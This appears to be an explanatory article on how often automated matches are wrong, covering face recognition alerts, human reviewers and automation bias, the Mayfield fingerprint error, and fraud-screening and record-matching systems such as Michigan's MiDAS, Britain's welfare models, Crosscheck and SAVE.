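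British Transport Police had about the same rate per face as the London force, but their only alert was wrong, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). One alert is too few to say much about the software, but it does show how the share of false alerts depends on who walks past. If nobody on the list passes the camera, every alert is false, however good the software is.

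The share of alerts that are false can also vary within one trial. At the Perth Royal Show, the Western Australian cameras scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts. At the trial's average rate of false alerts per face, one or two of those, or about 10%, would be false. At the same rate, fewer than 3% of alerts in the other deployments would be false. An officer at the show should have been more doubtful of an alert than officers at the other deployments, even with the same camera and score.

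A small watchlist also keeps false alerts down. The Western Australian list had more than 4,000 people, according to The Greek Herald's *Zempilas backs WA facial recognition trial*. Checking 1.38 million faces against 4,000 people takes about 5.5 billion comparisons, so the trial produced roughly one false alert per 600 million comparisons. At that rate, a single search of the 70 billion images that Clearview AI advertises would produce more than 100 false hits.

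Eight of the ten false alerts in London involved Black people. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends partly on who the cameras scanned. If half of the people scanned were Black and everyone had the same chance of a false alert, the chance that eight or more of the ten would be Black is about 5%. If only a fifth were Black, the chance would be less than 1 in 10,000. The makeup of the watchlist also matters, since people who look alike tend to come from the same group.

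Officers can usually check a live alert within minutes, because the person is standing in front of them. The BBC reports that no false alert in London led to an arrest. But South West Londoner reports that officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, even though he had shown them several identity documents. Those documents should have outweighed the alert.

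### The police case for face recognition

London's police credit live facial recognition with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, more than a quarter of them of people involved in violence against women and girls, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). By then the technology had led to a total of more than 1,400 arrests, and more than 1,000 of those people had been charged or cautioned. Charges and cautions are better evidence of what the matches are worth than a count of alerts, because they usually rest on something besides the face match.

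The Metropolitan Police fixed cameras in place in Croydon, south London, for six months and made more than 170 arrests. Crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier, according to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The arrests resulted directly from the pilot, but the fall in crime is harder to attribute to the cameras because a year-on-year comparison cannot separate their effect from other changes in Croydon.

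Western Australia's police made 122 arrests and found ten people whose welfare they were concerned about. They also identified and spoke to 146 registered sex offenders, so half of all alerts led to such a check. An alert can be correct even if the person isn't wanted for a crime. Big Brother Watch (2025), which campaigns against live recognition, similarly argues that police in London were not mainly finding serious wanted criminals.

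These figures don't include people on a watchlist who walked past unrecognised. Raising the threshold would reduce false alerts and increase misses, but only the false alerts would appear in the published totals. To measure misses, police could add volunteers to the list and have them walk past the cameras.

The argument for retrospective searches rests more on what the programs can do. Grother's results show that one program can find a man among 12 million other people from a photograph in profile, which no detective could do by hand. A correct lead can give police a name they didn't have, and a wrong one does little harm if they check it and drop it. It is much harder to establish how often each happens.

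### Counting wrongful arrests

In June 2026, CBS News's *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counted over a dozen US wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification* had earlier counted Lipps as at least the ninth American wrongly arrested this way. Such counts depend on which cases become known and on how large a part the face match must have played for a case to be included. Detroit alone had three known allegations by August 2023, according to Fortune (2023). They came from Williams, a woman named Woodruff, and Michael Oliver, who said he lost his job because of the arrest.

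Nobody can calculate an error rate from a dozen known wrongful arrests without knowing how many searches police ran. The rate would be one in 1,000 if they ran 12,000 searches, and one in 100,000 if they ran 1.2 million. The United States has no national register of these searches, or of how many produced a correct lead, a wrong lead that police dropped, or an arrest.

Even a complete register would miss errors that nobody discovered. Police may never tell a suspect that they found him through a face search, and someone who pleads guilty to avoid a longer sentence may never challenge the match. Lipps could use bank records to prove where she was. Someone who paid only in cash might have had no such proof, in which case her arrest would have been counted as a success.

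## Human checks that repeat the search's error

Before Angela Lipps's arrest, a Fargo detective compared the surveillance video with photographs of her and decided she appeared to match. A face recognition program returns people because they resemble the person in the image, so an innocent person on its list will often look like a match to a detective too. Yet police often treat the detective's check as a second piece of evidence.

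Bayes' rule handles a second piece of evidence with another multiplication:

new odds = odds after the hit × P(new evidence, given the hit and a true match) / P(new evidence, given the hit and a false match)

The denominator of this fraction refers to wrong candidates that the search returned, not to strangers in general. Suppose a candidate has a 40% probability of being the source after the search (odds of 2 to 3), and a reviewer then says the two faces match. In tests, this reviewer accepted 90% of true matches and 5% of pairs of random strangers. That seems to give a likelihood ratio (LR) of 18, which would raise the odds to 12 to 1 and the probability to 92%.

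But if the candidate is the wrong man, he is one of the best lookalikes in a pool of perhaps a million. If the reviewer accepts 45% of such lookalikes, the LR is only 2, and the probability rises to 57%. The reviewer's skill is the same in both calculations, but the 5% came from pairs that were much easier to tell apart.

The LR of 18 would be correct if the two pieces of evidence were conditionally independent, meaning that if you already knew whether the candidate was the source, learning of the hit would not change your estimate of how likely the reviewer is to accept him. Two comparisons of the same faces rarely meet that condition.

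### How well reviewers catch false matches

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. They collected false matches that four commercial face programs had made on good-quality portraits of about 2,000 people, and showed these matches to 801 reviewers with no training in comparing faces. Each reviewer judged nine pairs of different people and three pairs of the same person, without seeing the program's result.

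The reviewers accepted 67% of the true pairs. They also accepted 8.5% of the false matches at the loosest setting, where between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 pairs of strangers score as high, and 21% at the strictest, where between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million do. A reviewer's "yes" therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 8 at the loosest setting, enough to raise a 40% probability to 84%, and about 3 at the strictest, enough to raise it to 68%.

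A strict threshold is still worth having. It cuts the number of false matches by a factor of about 100, and that reduction far outweighs the reviewers' higher error rate on those that remain.

The choice of program also mattered. The published results imply that, at the strictest setting, reviewers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two programs but about 29% from another, although all four programs were similarly accurate on their own. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that agencies test how well reviewers catch a program's errors before buying the program.

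They expect trained examiners to do better than their volunteers. But their pictures were sharp and their pool was far smaller than those police search, so real searches may produce harder cases. Three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may also have made reviewers more willing to reject a match.

Experience alone does not make people good at checking face search results. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested 24 Australian passport staff who did this as part of their jobs. A program picked lists of eight similar faces from more than a million passport photographs, and half of the lists included the right person. The staff gave the correct answer for 48.1% of the lists, and untrained people for 47.6%. Somebody who always answered "not on the list" would have scored 50%.

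Seven specialist examiners got 69.1% right, mainly because they picked fewer wrong faces. The task was hard because the photographs could be ten years apart, many showed children, and participants had 18 seconds per list. But people also made many errors on lists without the right person, where ageing could not have hidden a true match. White and colleagues conclude that the program's lookalikes were easier to mistake for the target than the wrong faces researchers picked by hand in earlier experiments.

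Officers who can see the person also miss some mismatches. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with the people presenting them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else.

Better software can make the reviewer's job harder. Argueta and colleagues describe an experiment by Eden Clothier and others that compared candidate lists from older and newer programs. People using the newer programs' lists found the right face less often when it was there and wrongly picked somebody more often when it was not. Longer lists also led to more false alarms and fewer correct matches when Rebecca Heyer and others gave professional face examiners lists of 10, 50 and 100 candidates.

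A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy when the image is bad. In *Peepers & Pixels*, 100 untrained people compared sharp photographs with blurred ones, in pairs as difficult as those a search might return. When the blurred face had only 10 pixels between the eyes, they accepted 44% of the true pairs and rejected 57% of the false ones, which is close to guessing. Their average certainty was still 77%, barely lower than with 30 pixels. A face recognition program judged 95% of the same 10-pixel pairs correctly.

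Some professionals are much better than this. In a test reported in Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018), the average error rate was above 30% for students and below 10% for professional groups. Noyes (2025) reports in *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage* that examiners also outperformed untrained people when one of the faces wore a mask. An overseer should therefore ask how well a particular reviewer performs on lookalikes rather than rely on a job title.

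### Witnesses and photo lineups

An eyewitness may repeat the error of a face search even though the witness, unlike a reviewer, saw the culprit in person. If police found the suspect through the search, he is in the lineup because he looks like the culprit, and the witness will also judge him by his looks.

Argueta and colleagues tested this with 104 students. The students learned a man's face by sorting photographs of him and others, took a one-minute break, and then viewed six lineup photographs one at a time. Some lineups included the man. In others, the researchers replaced him with the top wrong match from a pool of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. The other five photographs, known as fillers, stayed the same.

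| Who was in the suspect's place | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Average confidence when picking anyone (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right man | 54.9% | 14.7% | 7.5 |
| Top wrong match from 500 images | 8.2% | 32.2% | 5.8 |
| Top wrong match from 5,000 images | 8.7% | 34.1% | 5.4 |
| Top wrong match from 24,000 images | 20.2% | 42.3% | 6.2 |

A student's choice of the suspect had a likelihood ratio (LR) of about 6.7 when the suspect came from the smallest pool, which would raise a 40% probability to 82%. When he came from the largest pool, the LR was only 2.7, which would raise the same 40% to 64%.

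The confidence figures are less clear. Students who picked someone were significantly more confident with the largest pool than with the pool of 5,000, but not significantly more confident than with the pool of 500. These averages also include students who picked a filler, so they do not measure confidence in the wrong suspect alone.

The result depends partly on the fillers. In a fair lineup, witnesses pick an innocent suspect no more often than they pick the average filler. With the largest pool, students picked the innocent suspect more than twice as often as the average filler. The fillers were the 21st to 25th closest faces in the pool of 5,000, so they looked less like the target than the best match from 24,000 did. Police could use closer lookalikes as fillers, but earlier research suggests that witnesses would then pick more fillers by mistake.

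The small set of targets also limits this experiment, as does the fact that the students had studied photographs rather than witnessed a crime. Different students saw the lineups with the right man and the lineups with the match from the largest pool. Argueta and colleagues expect a stronger effect in police pools, which can be thousands of times larger, but have not tested pools that large.

Sometimes the person who views the lineup did not see the crime. Fitzgerald (2026), in *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong*, describes one such case in Detroit, where a security guard picked the suspect from a set of photographs. Someone who knows the culprit only from video is in effect another reviewer, comparing the same pictures the program compared.

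### Reviewers who know the program's answer

Police reviewers usually know what the program concluded, which can lead to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated result too much. The reviewers in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment did not know the program's conclusion.

In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) showed people pairs of faces together with a simulated program's verdict. The verdicts made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the program alone. They often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs that more than 89% of people judge correctly without help. They also overruled many of its correct decisions.

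Suppose the reviewer in the 57% example knows the verdict and, as a result, accepts 96% of true matches and 72% of lookalikes. The LR falls from 2 to 1.33, so the reviewer's acceptance raises the candidate's probability from 40% to only 47%. If the reviewer accepted every hit, the LR would be 1 and the probability would stay at 40%.

Combining human and computer decisions can still improve accuracy. UNSW Sydney (2018) describes research in which the combination was the most accurate approach. Edakoth and colleagues distinguish such systems, which combine separate judgments by people and programs, from the usual arrangement, in which a person reviews a decision the program has already made.

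### The Mayfield fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked other countries to help identify it. The FBI compared the print with millions of others by computer and got a list of 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner concluded that the print was Mayfield's. A second examiner and a unit chief agreed.

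The FBI arrested Mayfield in May, and a court-appointed expert also attributed the print to him. Spanish police then identified it as belonging to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian whose prints were not in the database the FBI had searched. Mayfield had spent 14 days in custody, according to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

The office's 2006 review found that Mayfield's and Daoud's prints were unusually alike. The first examiner had marked 15 points of agreement between Mayfield's print and the one on the bag, and other examiners later used ten of the same points to identify Daoud. The review concluded that a search of a huge database is far more likely to turn up such a close wrong match than an investigation that begins with a suspect. One fingerprint expert told the investigators he had seen 25 to 30 wrong identifications in 14 years on a certification board, all but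 one of them after a computer search. He did not say how many correct identifications came from such searches, so his figures don't give an error rate.

The other five points did not exist on Daoud's finger. The print was unclear in those places, and the examiners had read details from Mayfield's print into it. These points looked like additional evidence for the match, but the examiners would not have seen them without looking at Mayfield's print.

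The second examiner and the unit chief both knew the first examiner's conclusion. A panel of fingerprint experts thought this had "tainted" their judgement. The Inspector General was less sure, because the court's expert made the same mistake even though he had no FBI colleague to contradict. But that expert also knew the FBI's conclusion, and later said that eight matching points had swayed him towards it.

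In April, before Mayfield's arrest, Spanish police told the FBI that his prints did not match. The FBI laboratory repeated that it was "absolutely confident". According to the Office of the Inspector General, the laboratory should have asked why the Spanish police disagreed and given the prints to a fresh examiner.

The FBI had also watched Mayfield around the clock and found nothing that linked him to the bombings, but it learned that he was a Muslim, had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case, and had contacts with suspected terrorists. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have reconsidered the match more sceptically if Mayfield's background had been different. Investigators who search a person's life for anything suspicious will often find something, much as Pollanen's system could flag innocent people by accepting any 15 of 1,000 attributes.

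### Evidence that does not depend on the resemblance

Whether evidence is independent depends on how police found the suspect. Fitzgerald points out that an innocent man found through a fingerprint is not especially likely to look like the culprit. A witness picking the suspect out of a lineup is therefore much stronger evidence if police found him through a fingerprint than if they found him through a face search. Similarly, a fingerprint match can strongly support a face match.

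In draft guidance that Fitzgerald quotes, the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group tells police not to corroborate a face search lead solely with an eyewitness identification. Detroit's police policy forbids arrests based only on a search lead and an eyewitness identification, and Indiana now requires other evidence before a lineup.

Bank records (such as those that cleared Lipps), phone locations and alibis can be independent of a face match, whether a detective or an AI agent gathers them. They can still be wrong, since someone may have lent out a bank card or phone, or a friend may lie, but a person's resemblance to the culprit does not cause these errors.

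In the earlier example with 5 million possible sources, phone records placing a man near the scene raised his odds a hundredfold. Phone records can also clear someone. Suppose the candidate's phone was in another state, as it would be for 2% of true sources and 90% of wrong candidates. A 40% probability then falls to about 1.5%. This is much stronger evidence than the opinion of a reviewer with an LR of 2, but it only helps if the police look for it. *Peepers & Pixels* notes that in known wrongful arrests, police often failed to check alibis or collect key evidence.

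Pictures can also provide partly independent evidence if they show something the program did not compare. Edakoth and colleagues mention scars, marks and tattoos, which a program may ignore. Porcha Woodruff, one of the people wrongly arrested in Detroit, was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, according to Argueta and colleagues, but the victim's description did not mention a pregnancy.

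Police can also check how the candidate's other photographs ranked, which requires no new evidence. Argueta and colleagues cite research suggesting that when those photographs do not rank near the top, the person sought may not be in the pool. In Robert Williams's case, the photograph ranked ninth came from his expired driving licence. According to *Peepers & Pixels*, his current licence photograph was also in the pool but was not among the 243 candidates. A second, older program listed neither picture.

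### Blind review and decoys

After the Mayfield case, the Office of the Inspector General recommended blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion. It also recommended that examiners record the features of a crime scene print before they see a candidate's print, so that they cannot read the candidate's features into it. In a face search, a blind reviewer would see the image and several candidates, but not the scores, the ranks or the first reviewer's choice.

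A lookalike is just as convincing to a blind reviewer. If a reviewer accepts 45% of lookalikes, each lookalike may have a 45% chance of fooling each reviewer. A second blind reviewer's agreement would then have another LR of 2 and raise the candidate's probability from 57% to 73%. Alternatively, 45% of lookalikes may fool every reviewer and the rest none. If reviewers also agree on every true match, the second reviewer will always agree with the first and add no information. Most cases probably fall between these extremes.

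Police can measure a reviewer's error rate by adding decoys, which are lookalikes already known to be the wrong person. If a reviewer accepts 90 of 200 decoys, the error rate on lookalikes is about 45%. The decoys must come from searches of pools as large as the real one, because testing with random strangers would produce the misleading 5% again. White and colleagues suggest adding known true matches to the candidate lists reviewers see at work, which would show how often reviewers miss the right person.

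Decoys can also strengthen the check in a single case. Suppose a blind reviewer sees the hit mixed with five decoys who look just as much like the person in the image, and may pick one face or none. If the hit is wrong, the reviewer has no reason to prefer it to the decoys and will pick it at most one time in six. If the reviewer would pick the true source 70% of the time, picking the hit has a likelihood ratio of at least 4.2, which raises a 40% probability that the hit is correct to at least 74%.

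Good decoys can be hard to find. The top hit is usually the closest face in the pool, so the next five candidates tend to be worse likenesses. The reviewer may then pick the hit simply because it is the best lookalike, as students did in the lineup experiment. Police could instead take decoys from the top results of a separate search of a similar-sized pool whose members could not have committed the crime.

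Decoys matter most where wrong hits are rare. White and colleagues cite laboratory research in which people checking photo ID became worse at spotting mismatches when mismatches were rare. In Western Australia's live recognition trial, about 97% of alerts were correct, so an officer could check dozens without seeing a wrong one. Mixing in decoys would give officers practice at rejecting wrong matches and show whether they still notice them.

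## Fraud screening and record matching

A welfare agency that screens claims for fraud, like the bank that checks its accounts, is looking for an unknown number of fraudsters rather than the source of a single trace. Suppose it screens a million claims, of which 0.5% are fraudulent, and its model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 2% of the honest ones. The model flags 4,000 of the 5,000 fraudulent claims and 19,900 of the 995,000 honest ones. Of the 23,900 flags, 4,000 are correct, a precision of about 17%.

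### Estimating the base rate from the pool

In practice the agency would not know in advance that 0.5% of claims are fraudulent, but with a large pool it can estimate the rate from the number of flags. If every claim were honest, the model would flag 2% of them, or 20,000. It flagged 23,900. A fraudulent claim has an 80% chance of being flagged instead of 2%, so each one adds 0.78 flags on average, and the 3,900 extra flags imply 5,000 frauds.

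When fraud is rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can change this estimate a lot. If the model actually flags 2.2% of honest claims, they account for about 22,000 flags, and the remaining flags imply only about 2,400 frauds. Precision then falls to 8%. If the rate were 2.39%, honest claims would account for every flag.

A random audit avoids this problem because staff pick claims by lottery, without using the model, and investigate each one fully. But 1,000 random claims would include only about five frauds, and could easily include two or nine by chance, so the agency would have to audit many more to estimate the fraud rate precisely.

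### Setting a limit on false flags

The false discovery rate is the expected share of flags that are wrong, which is 83% in this example. In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure for keeping this rate below a chosen limit. The procedure needs a p-value for each claim. Here, a claim's p-value is the share of honest claims that score at least as high, so a p-value of 0.002 means 1 in 500 honest claims would score that high.

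Suppose an agency has ten claims and will accept a false discovery rate of 10%. It lists the claims from smallest p-value to largest and multiplies each p-value by ten. The result is the number of false flags it should expect if all ten claims were honest and it flagged every claim with a p-value that low or lower. It then divides this result by the number of claims it would flag.

| Rank | p-value | Expected false flags | Expected false flags ÷ claims flagged |
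|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.24 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.28 | 9.3% |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.35 | 8.8% |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 18% |
| 6 | 0.21 | 2.1 | 35% |

The other four claims have still larger p-values, and their figures are above 50%. The last row with a figure at or below 10% is the fourth, so the agency flags the first four claims, including the second, even though its figure is 12%.

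Benjamini and Hochberg proved that this keeps the false discovery rate within the limit if the p-values are correct and independent. The limit applies to the average over many lists, so one list of four flags might contain no errors and another might contain two. An older method, the Bonferroni correction, instead limits the chance of making even one false flag. With ten claims and a limit of 10%, the agency would flag only claims with p-values up to 0.01, which leaves one claim instead of four.

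The agency with a million claims would have to raise its threshold a long way to meet the same limit. Suppose a higher threshold catches 40% of the frauds and flags only 1 in 5,000 honest claims. The agency then gets 2,000 correct flags and 199 false ones, a false discovery rate of 9%. But it misses 3,000 frauds instead of 1,000. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed fraud does compared with a false flag.

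### The chance that one particular flag is wrong

If the agency audits all 2,199 flagged claimants, it can expect about 200 of them to be honest. That estimate is enough to decide whether the audits are worth their cost, but not to judge an individual claimant, because some flags are much weaker than others.

The statistician Bradley Efron and his colleagues developed a measure for this, the local false discovery rate. It is the chance that a flag with a particular score is wrong:

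local false discovery rate = honest claims expected at that score / all claims at that score

Suppose that the model scores claims from 0 to 100 and that the threshold is 90. The 2,199 flags might divide like this:

| Score | Flagged claims | Expected honest claims | Local false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 92 | 250 | 120 | 48% |
| 92 to 96 | 700 | 64 | 9% |
| Above 96 | 1,249 | 15 | 1% |

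A claimant who scored 91 has a 52% probability of fraud, although the list as a whole is 91% correct. Suppose she then produces payslips that are 20 times as likely to exist if her claim is honest as if it is fraudulent. The probability of fraud falls to about 5%.

The list can also improve without her case getting any stronger. If a criminal gang files 2,000 blatant claims and the model catches them all, the list's false discovery rate drops from 9% to under 5%. The agency could then lower its threshold and still meet its 10% limit, which would add more claims as doubtful as hers.

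The agency can get most of what the formula needs from the pool. It can count the claims at each score and use Efron's method to estimate the curve for honest claims from the middle of the range, where nearly everyone is honest. The method is weakest where it extends that curve to the highest scores. Honest people with unusual lives, such as shift workers whose pay changes every week, may score far above the typical honest claimant, and the method would then count them as fraud. The curve is especially hard to estimate when flags come from many weak attributes that tend to occur together, as they can in the system that Pollanen imagined.

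### When only investigated cases have outcomes

Agencies usually learn whether a flag was right only if somebody investigates it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Suppose the agency with 23,900 flags has enough staff to investigate the 1,000 highest scores, and 700 turn out to be fraudulent. It may report a precision of 70%, although the precision of all its flags is 17%. If it hires more investigators, less than 70% of the next batch will be fraudulent, because those flags have lower scores.

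The agency can correct the figure by investigating a random sample of 500 of the other 22,900 flags. It should find about 72 frauds, or 14%, which implies about 3,300 frauds among those flags and 4,000 in total. To find out how much fraud the model misses, the agency also has to audit claims the model did not flag. Only about 1 in 1,000 of those is fraudulent, so even 5,000 audits would find only about five.

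Without random audits, the problem can get worse each time the agency retrains its model. If investigators have mostly checked self-employed people, most of the known frauds will involve self-employed people, and a model trained on those cases will flag more self-employed people for investigation.

Banks face an extreme form of this with money-laundering alerts. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 those institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity with the government, or one report for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of their reports.

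Neither percentage measures precision, the share of alerts that were right, because one report can cover several alerts and a bank files it on suspicion, without knowing whether anyone has laundered money. Police may also use a report without contacting the bank. The staff who close alerts, or AI agents doing the same work, therefore rarely find out which alerts were right.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

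From late 2013 to mid-2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS that could flag a claim and rule that the claimant had committed fraud. It flagged 53,633 cases, and the state reviewed some of them and found that 93% of those findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

That figure does not apply to every case. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's later announcement, *unemployment insurance agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covers about 28,000 cases in which staff played some part. The agency had reviewed 14,454 of them and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. If the same rate held for the rest, about 13,300 of the 28,000 findings were wrong. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that at least 20,000 people were falsely accused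 while the system ran without active human oversight. Together these figures suggest that roughly 60% of all the flagged cases were wrong.

Staff involvement may have prevented some errors, but the two groups of cases may also have differed from the start. A 47.5% error rate after a human check is still very high for an official finding of fraud.

Appeals were an earlier sign of the errors, with only 8% of appealed fraud findings upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Innocent people have more reason to appeal, so the share of findings overturned on appeal would normally overstate the error rate. Here that share, 92%, was about right for the fully automated cases but nearly twice the true error rate for cases with staff involvement. Many people could not appeal in time because the agency had not notified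 them properly.

Chance resemblance had little to do with these errors. Government Technology reports that records obtained by the Detroit Free Press point to a fault in importing data, so that the system often accused people without having all the information it needed. The agency linked 72% of the reversals it described in 2017 to averaged quarterly wages. If a woman earns $5,200 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits, averaging gives her wages of $400 for every week of the quarter, and she appears to have been working while she claimed.

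Staff needed weekly pay records from the employer. A stricter threshold would not have fixed the problem, because procedures for controlling false discoveries rely on the agency knowing how honest claims score, and here the faulty data made honest claims look fraudulent. Checking the same averaged wages again would not have helped either.

### Britain's welfare models

People who apply for Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for those on low incomes, can ask for an advance before their first regular payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to score these requests. It scores almost a million a year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*. Staff review the requests that the model rates as high-risk and decide whether to pay.

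DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers the year to March 2025. Staff confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often among high-risk requests as in a random comparison sample. The department says that sample mixed high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". It may have meant that it drew the same fraction of each group, which would make the sample resemble requests in general. It can't have meant that half the sample was high-risk, because the sample would then have at least half the high-risk group's fraud rate, and the ratio could not exceed 2.

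Precision depends on the fraud rate as well as the ratio. If 1% of requests are fraudulent, a model that does 2.9 times better than chance has a precision of about 3%. The department estimates fraud and error on advances at between zero and £60 million out of £0.8 billion, or up to 7.5% of the money. If 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, the precision would be about 22%.

In a letter to Parliament (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*), the department's top official says the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent. Its comparison sample could supply at least a rough estimate if the department published the results. Schofield also reports that in three years staff rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, which directly saved less than £5 million. At a million requests a year, that is about 1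 in 400 of all requests. If 1% of requests were fraudulent, the model would have helped stop a quarter of them at most. Schofield credits the department's wider controls with preventing much more. The department sent Parliament a newer assessment of the model in July 2026 (DWP, 2026, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*).

A flag can also be more likely to be correct for some groups than for others. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely as those aged 35 to 44 to get a high-risk rating, but their flags were 0.58 times as likely to be correct. If 20% of flags for the younger group were correct, fewer than 12% would be correct for the older group. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to get a flag, but their flags were correct about as often. The department said it would retrain the model to reduce such differences.

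"Correct" here means that a member of staff refused the advance, so the figures include any mistakes the staff made. The department takes a sensible precaution against automation bias by mixing high-risk requests with randomly chosen low-risk ones. Staff see no risk rating and do not know that the model picked the case. The low-risk requests work much like the decoys in a blind face review, and they also show how much fraud the model misses.

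The Department for Work and Pensions measures fraud across Universal Credit by investigating a random sample of claims. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives the result for 2025–26, an overpayment of 8.5% of spending on the benefit, including 6.8% through fraud. These are shares of money, and the share of claims involving fraud could be higher or lower. The department is now testing a model that picks claims for review, with staff making the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department could compare the results of those reviews with the results from its random sample.

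In October 2026 an opposition MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation and what share of the referrals staff had upheld. The department gave neither figure and replied that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records. That reply is consistent with using the advances model if a staff review before payment does not count as a fraud investigation.

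### Matching names and birthdates

Agencies also look for fraud by comparing one list of people with another. In 2005 Kansas started Crosscheck, a program to find voters registered in more than one state. It compared first names, last names, dates of birth and the last four digits of Social Security numbers, according to *Advancement on Security Applications of Private Intersection Sum Protocol* (2023). Where the digits were missing, a match could rest on name and birthdate alone.

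A shared name and birthdate is weak evidence that two voter records belong to the same person if the name is common. Suppose two states each have 1,000 voters called Robert Smith, with birthdates spread evenly over 60 years. There are a million ways to pair a man from one state with a man from the other, and about 1 pair in 21,900 will share a birthdate by chance, so the comparison will produce about 46 false matches. If the last four digits of their Social Security numbers must also agree, the expected number falls to about 0.005.

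Sharad Goel, Marc Meredith and colleagues used this kind of calculation in *One Person, One Vote* (2020) to estimate how many Americans voted twice in the 2012 presidential election. They counted pairs of votes under the same name and birthdate, and compared the total with the number expected by chance. From the excess, they estimated that about 1 voter in 4,000 had cast two ballots. An audit suggested the true rate may be lower, because officials sometimes record the wrong person as having voted.

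They also tested a proposal to use Crosscheck's matches to cancel the older of two registrations that shared a name and birthdate. In states that shared Social Security data, this could have impeded about 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented. Even when both registrations belong to one person, that person may have moved and never cancelled the old one. Kansas suspended Crosscheck indefinitely in December 2019 to settle a lawsuit.

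Record-matching companies often quote their match rate, the share of records for which they find any match. They can raise it by accepting looser matches. *Match Rate Is Not Match Quality* (2026) examined voter records that two vendors had linked to the advertising identifiers on phones and tablets. Each voter record had 3.4 identifiers on average, and a single link led to 300 Apple identifiers and 300 Android ones. Some people own several devices, but families also share tablets, and some of the vendors' matches identified only a household.

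### Citizenship checks on voter rolls

The Trump administration has urged states to check their voter rolls with SAVE, a federal data system it overhauled to look for noncitizens. A lower court found that the system violated federal privacy protections, but the Supreme Court allowed its use in September 2026, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

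*After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (News From The States, 2026) reports an examination that found that 22% of the people SAVE flagged as possible noncitizens were US citizens, so the precision was at most 78%. That is far better than most of the systems described so far.

As with live face recognition, the error rate per person checked can be tiny even when many of the matches are wrong. Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026) reports that Texas ran its 18 million registered voters through SAVE in the autumn of 2025, and that state officials announced that October that they had found 2,724 possible noncitizens. If 22% of those were citizens, SAVE wrongly flagged about 600 people, or 1 in 30,000 voters.

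Citizenship records also go out of date. If an agency recorded a woman's status before she became a citizen, its file may still list her as a noncitizen. The match is then to the right person, so comparing names and birthdates more carefully would not reveal the error. Checking the same file again would repeat it, but a passport or naturalisation certificate would correct it.

### Child benefit and travel records

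HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally lose it if they move abroad. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants to the Home Office, which compared them with airline passenger data to identify those who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches, about 2% of the sample. More than half of the matched claimants HMRC investigated were ineligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

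The pilot did well partly because HMRC wanted to know whether the family still lived in Britain, and a long absence is a close proxy for that. HMRC also knew the travel data could be wrong, since people book flights and then cancel. Before contacting anyone, experienced staff checked tax records for signs that the claimant was still working in Britain. A cancelled flight doesn't affect an employer's payroll, so the tax records were independent evidence. The check removed 527 matches and raised the share of ineligible claimants among the remaining matches from 54% to 61%.

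In August 2025 HMRC extended the scheme but dropped the employment check from the start of the process, because it had to use temporary staff who lacked the experience to carry it out. It suspended each family's payments as soon as it opened an enquiry.

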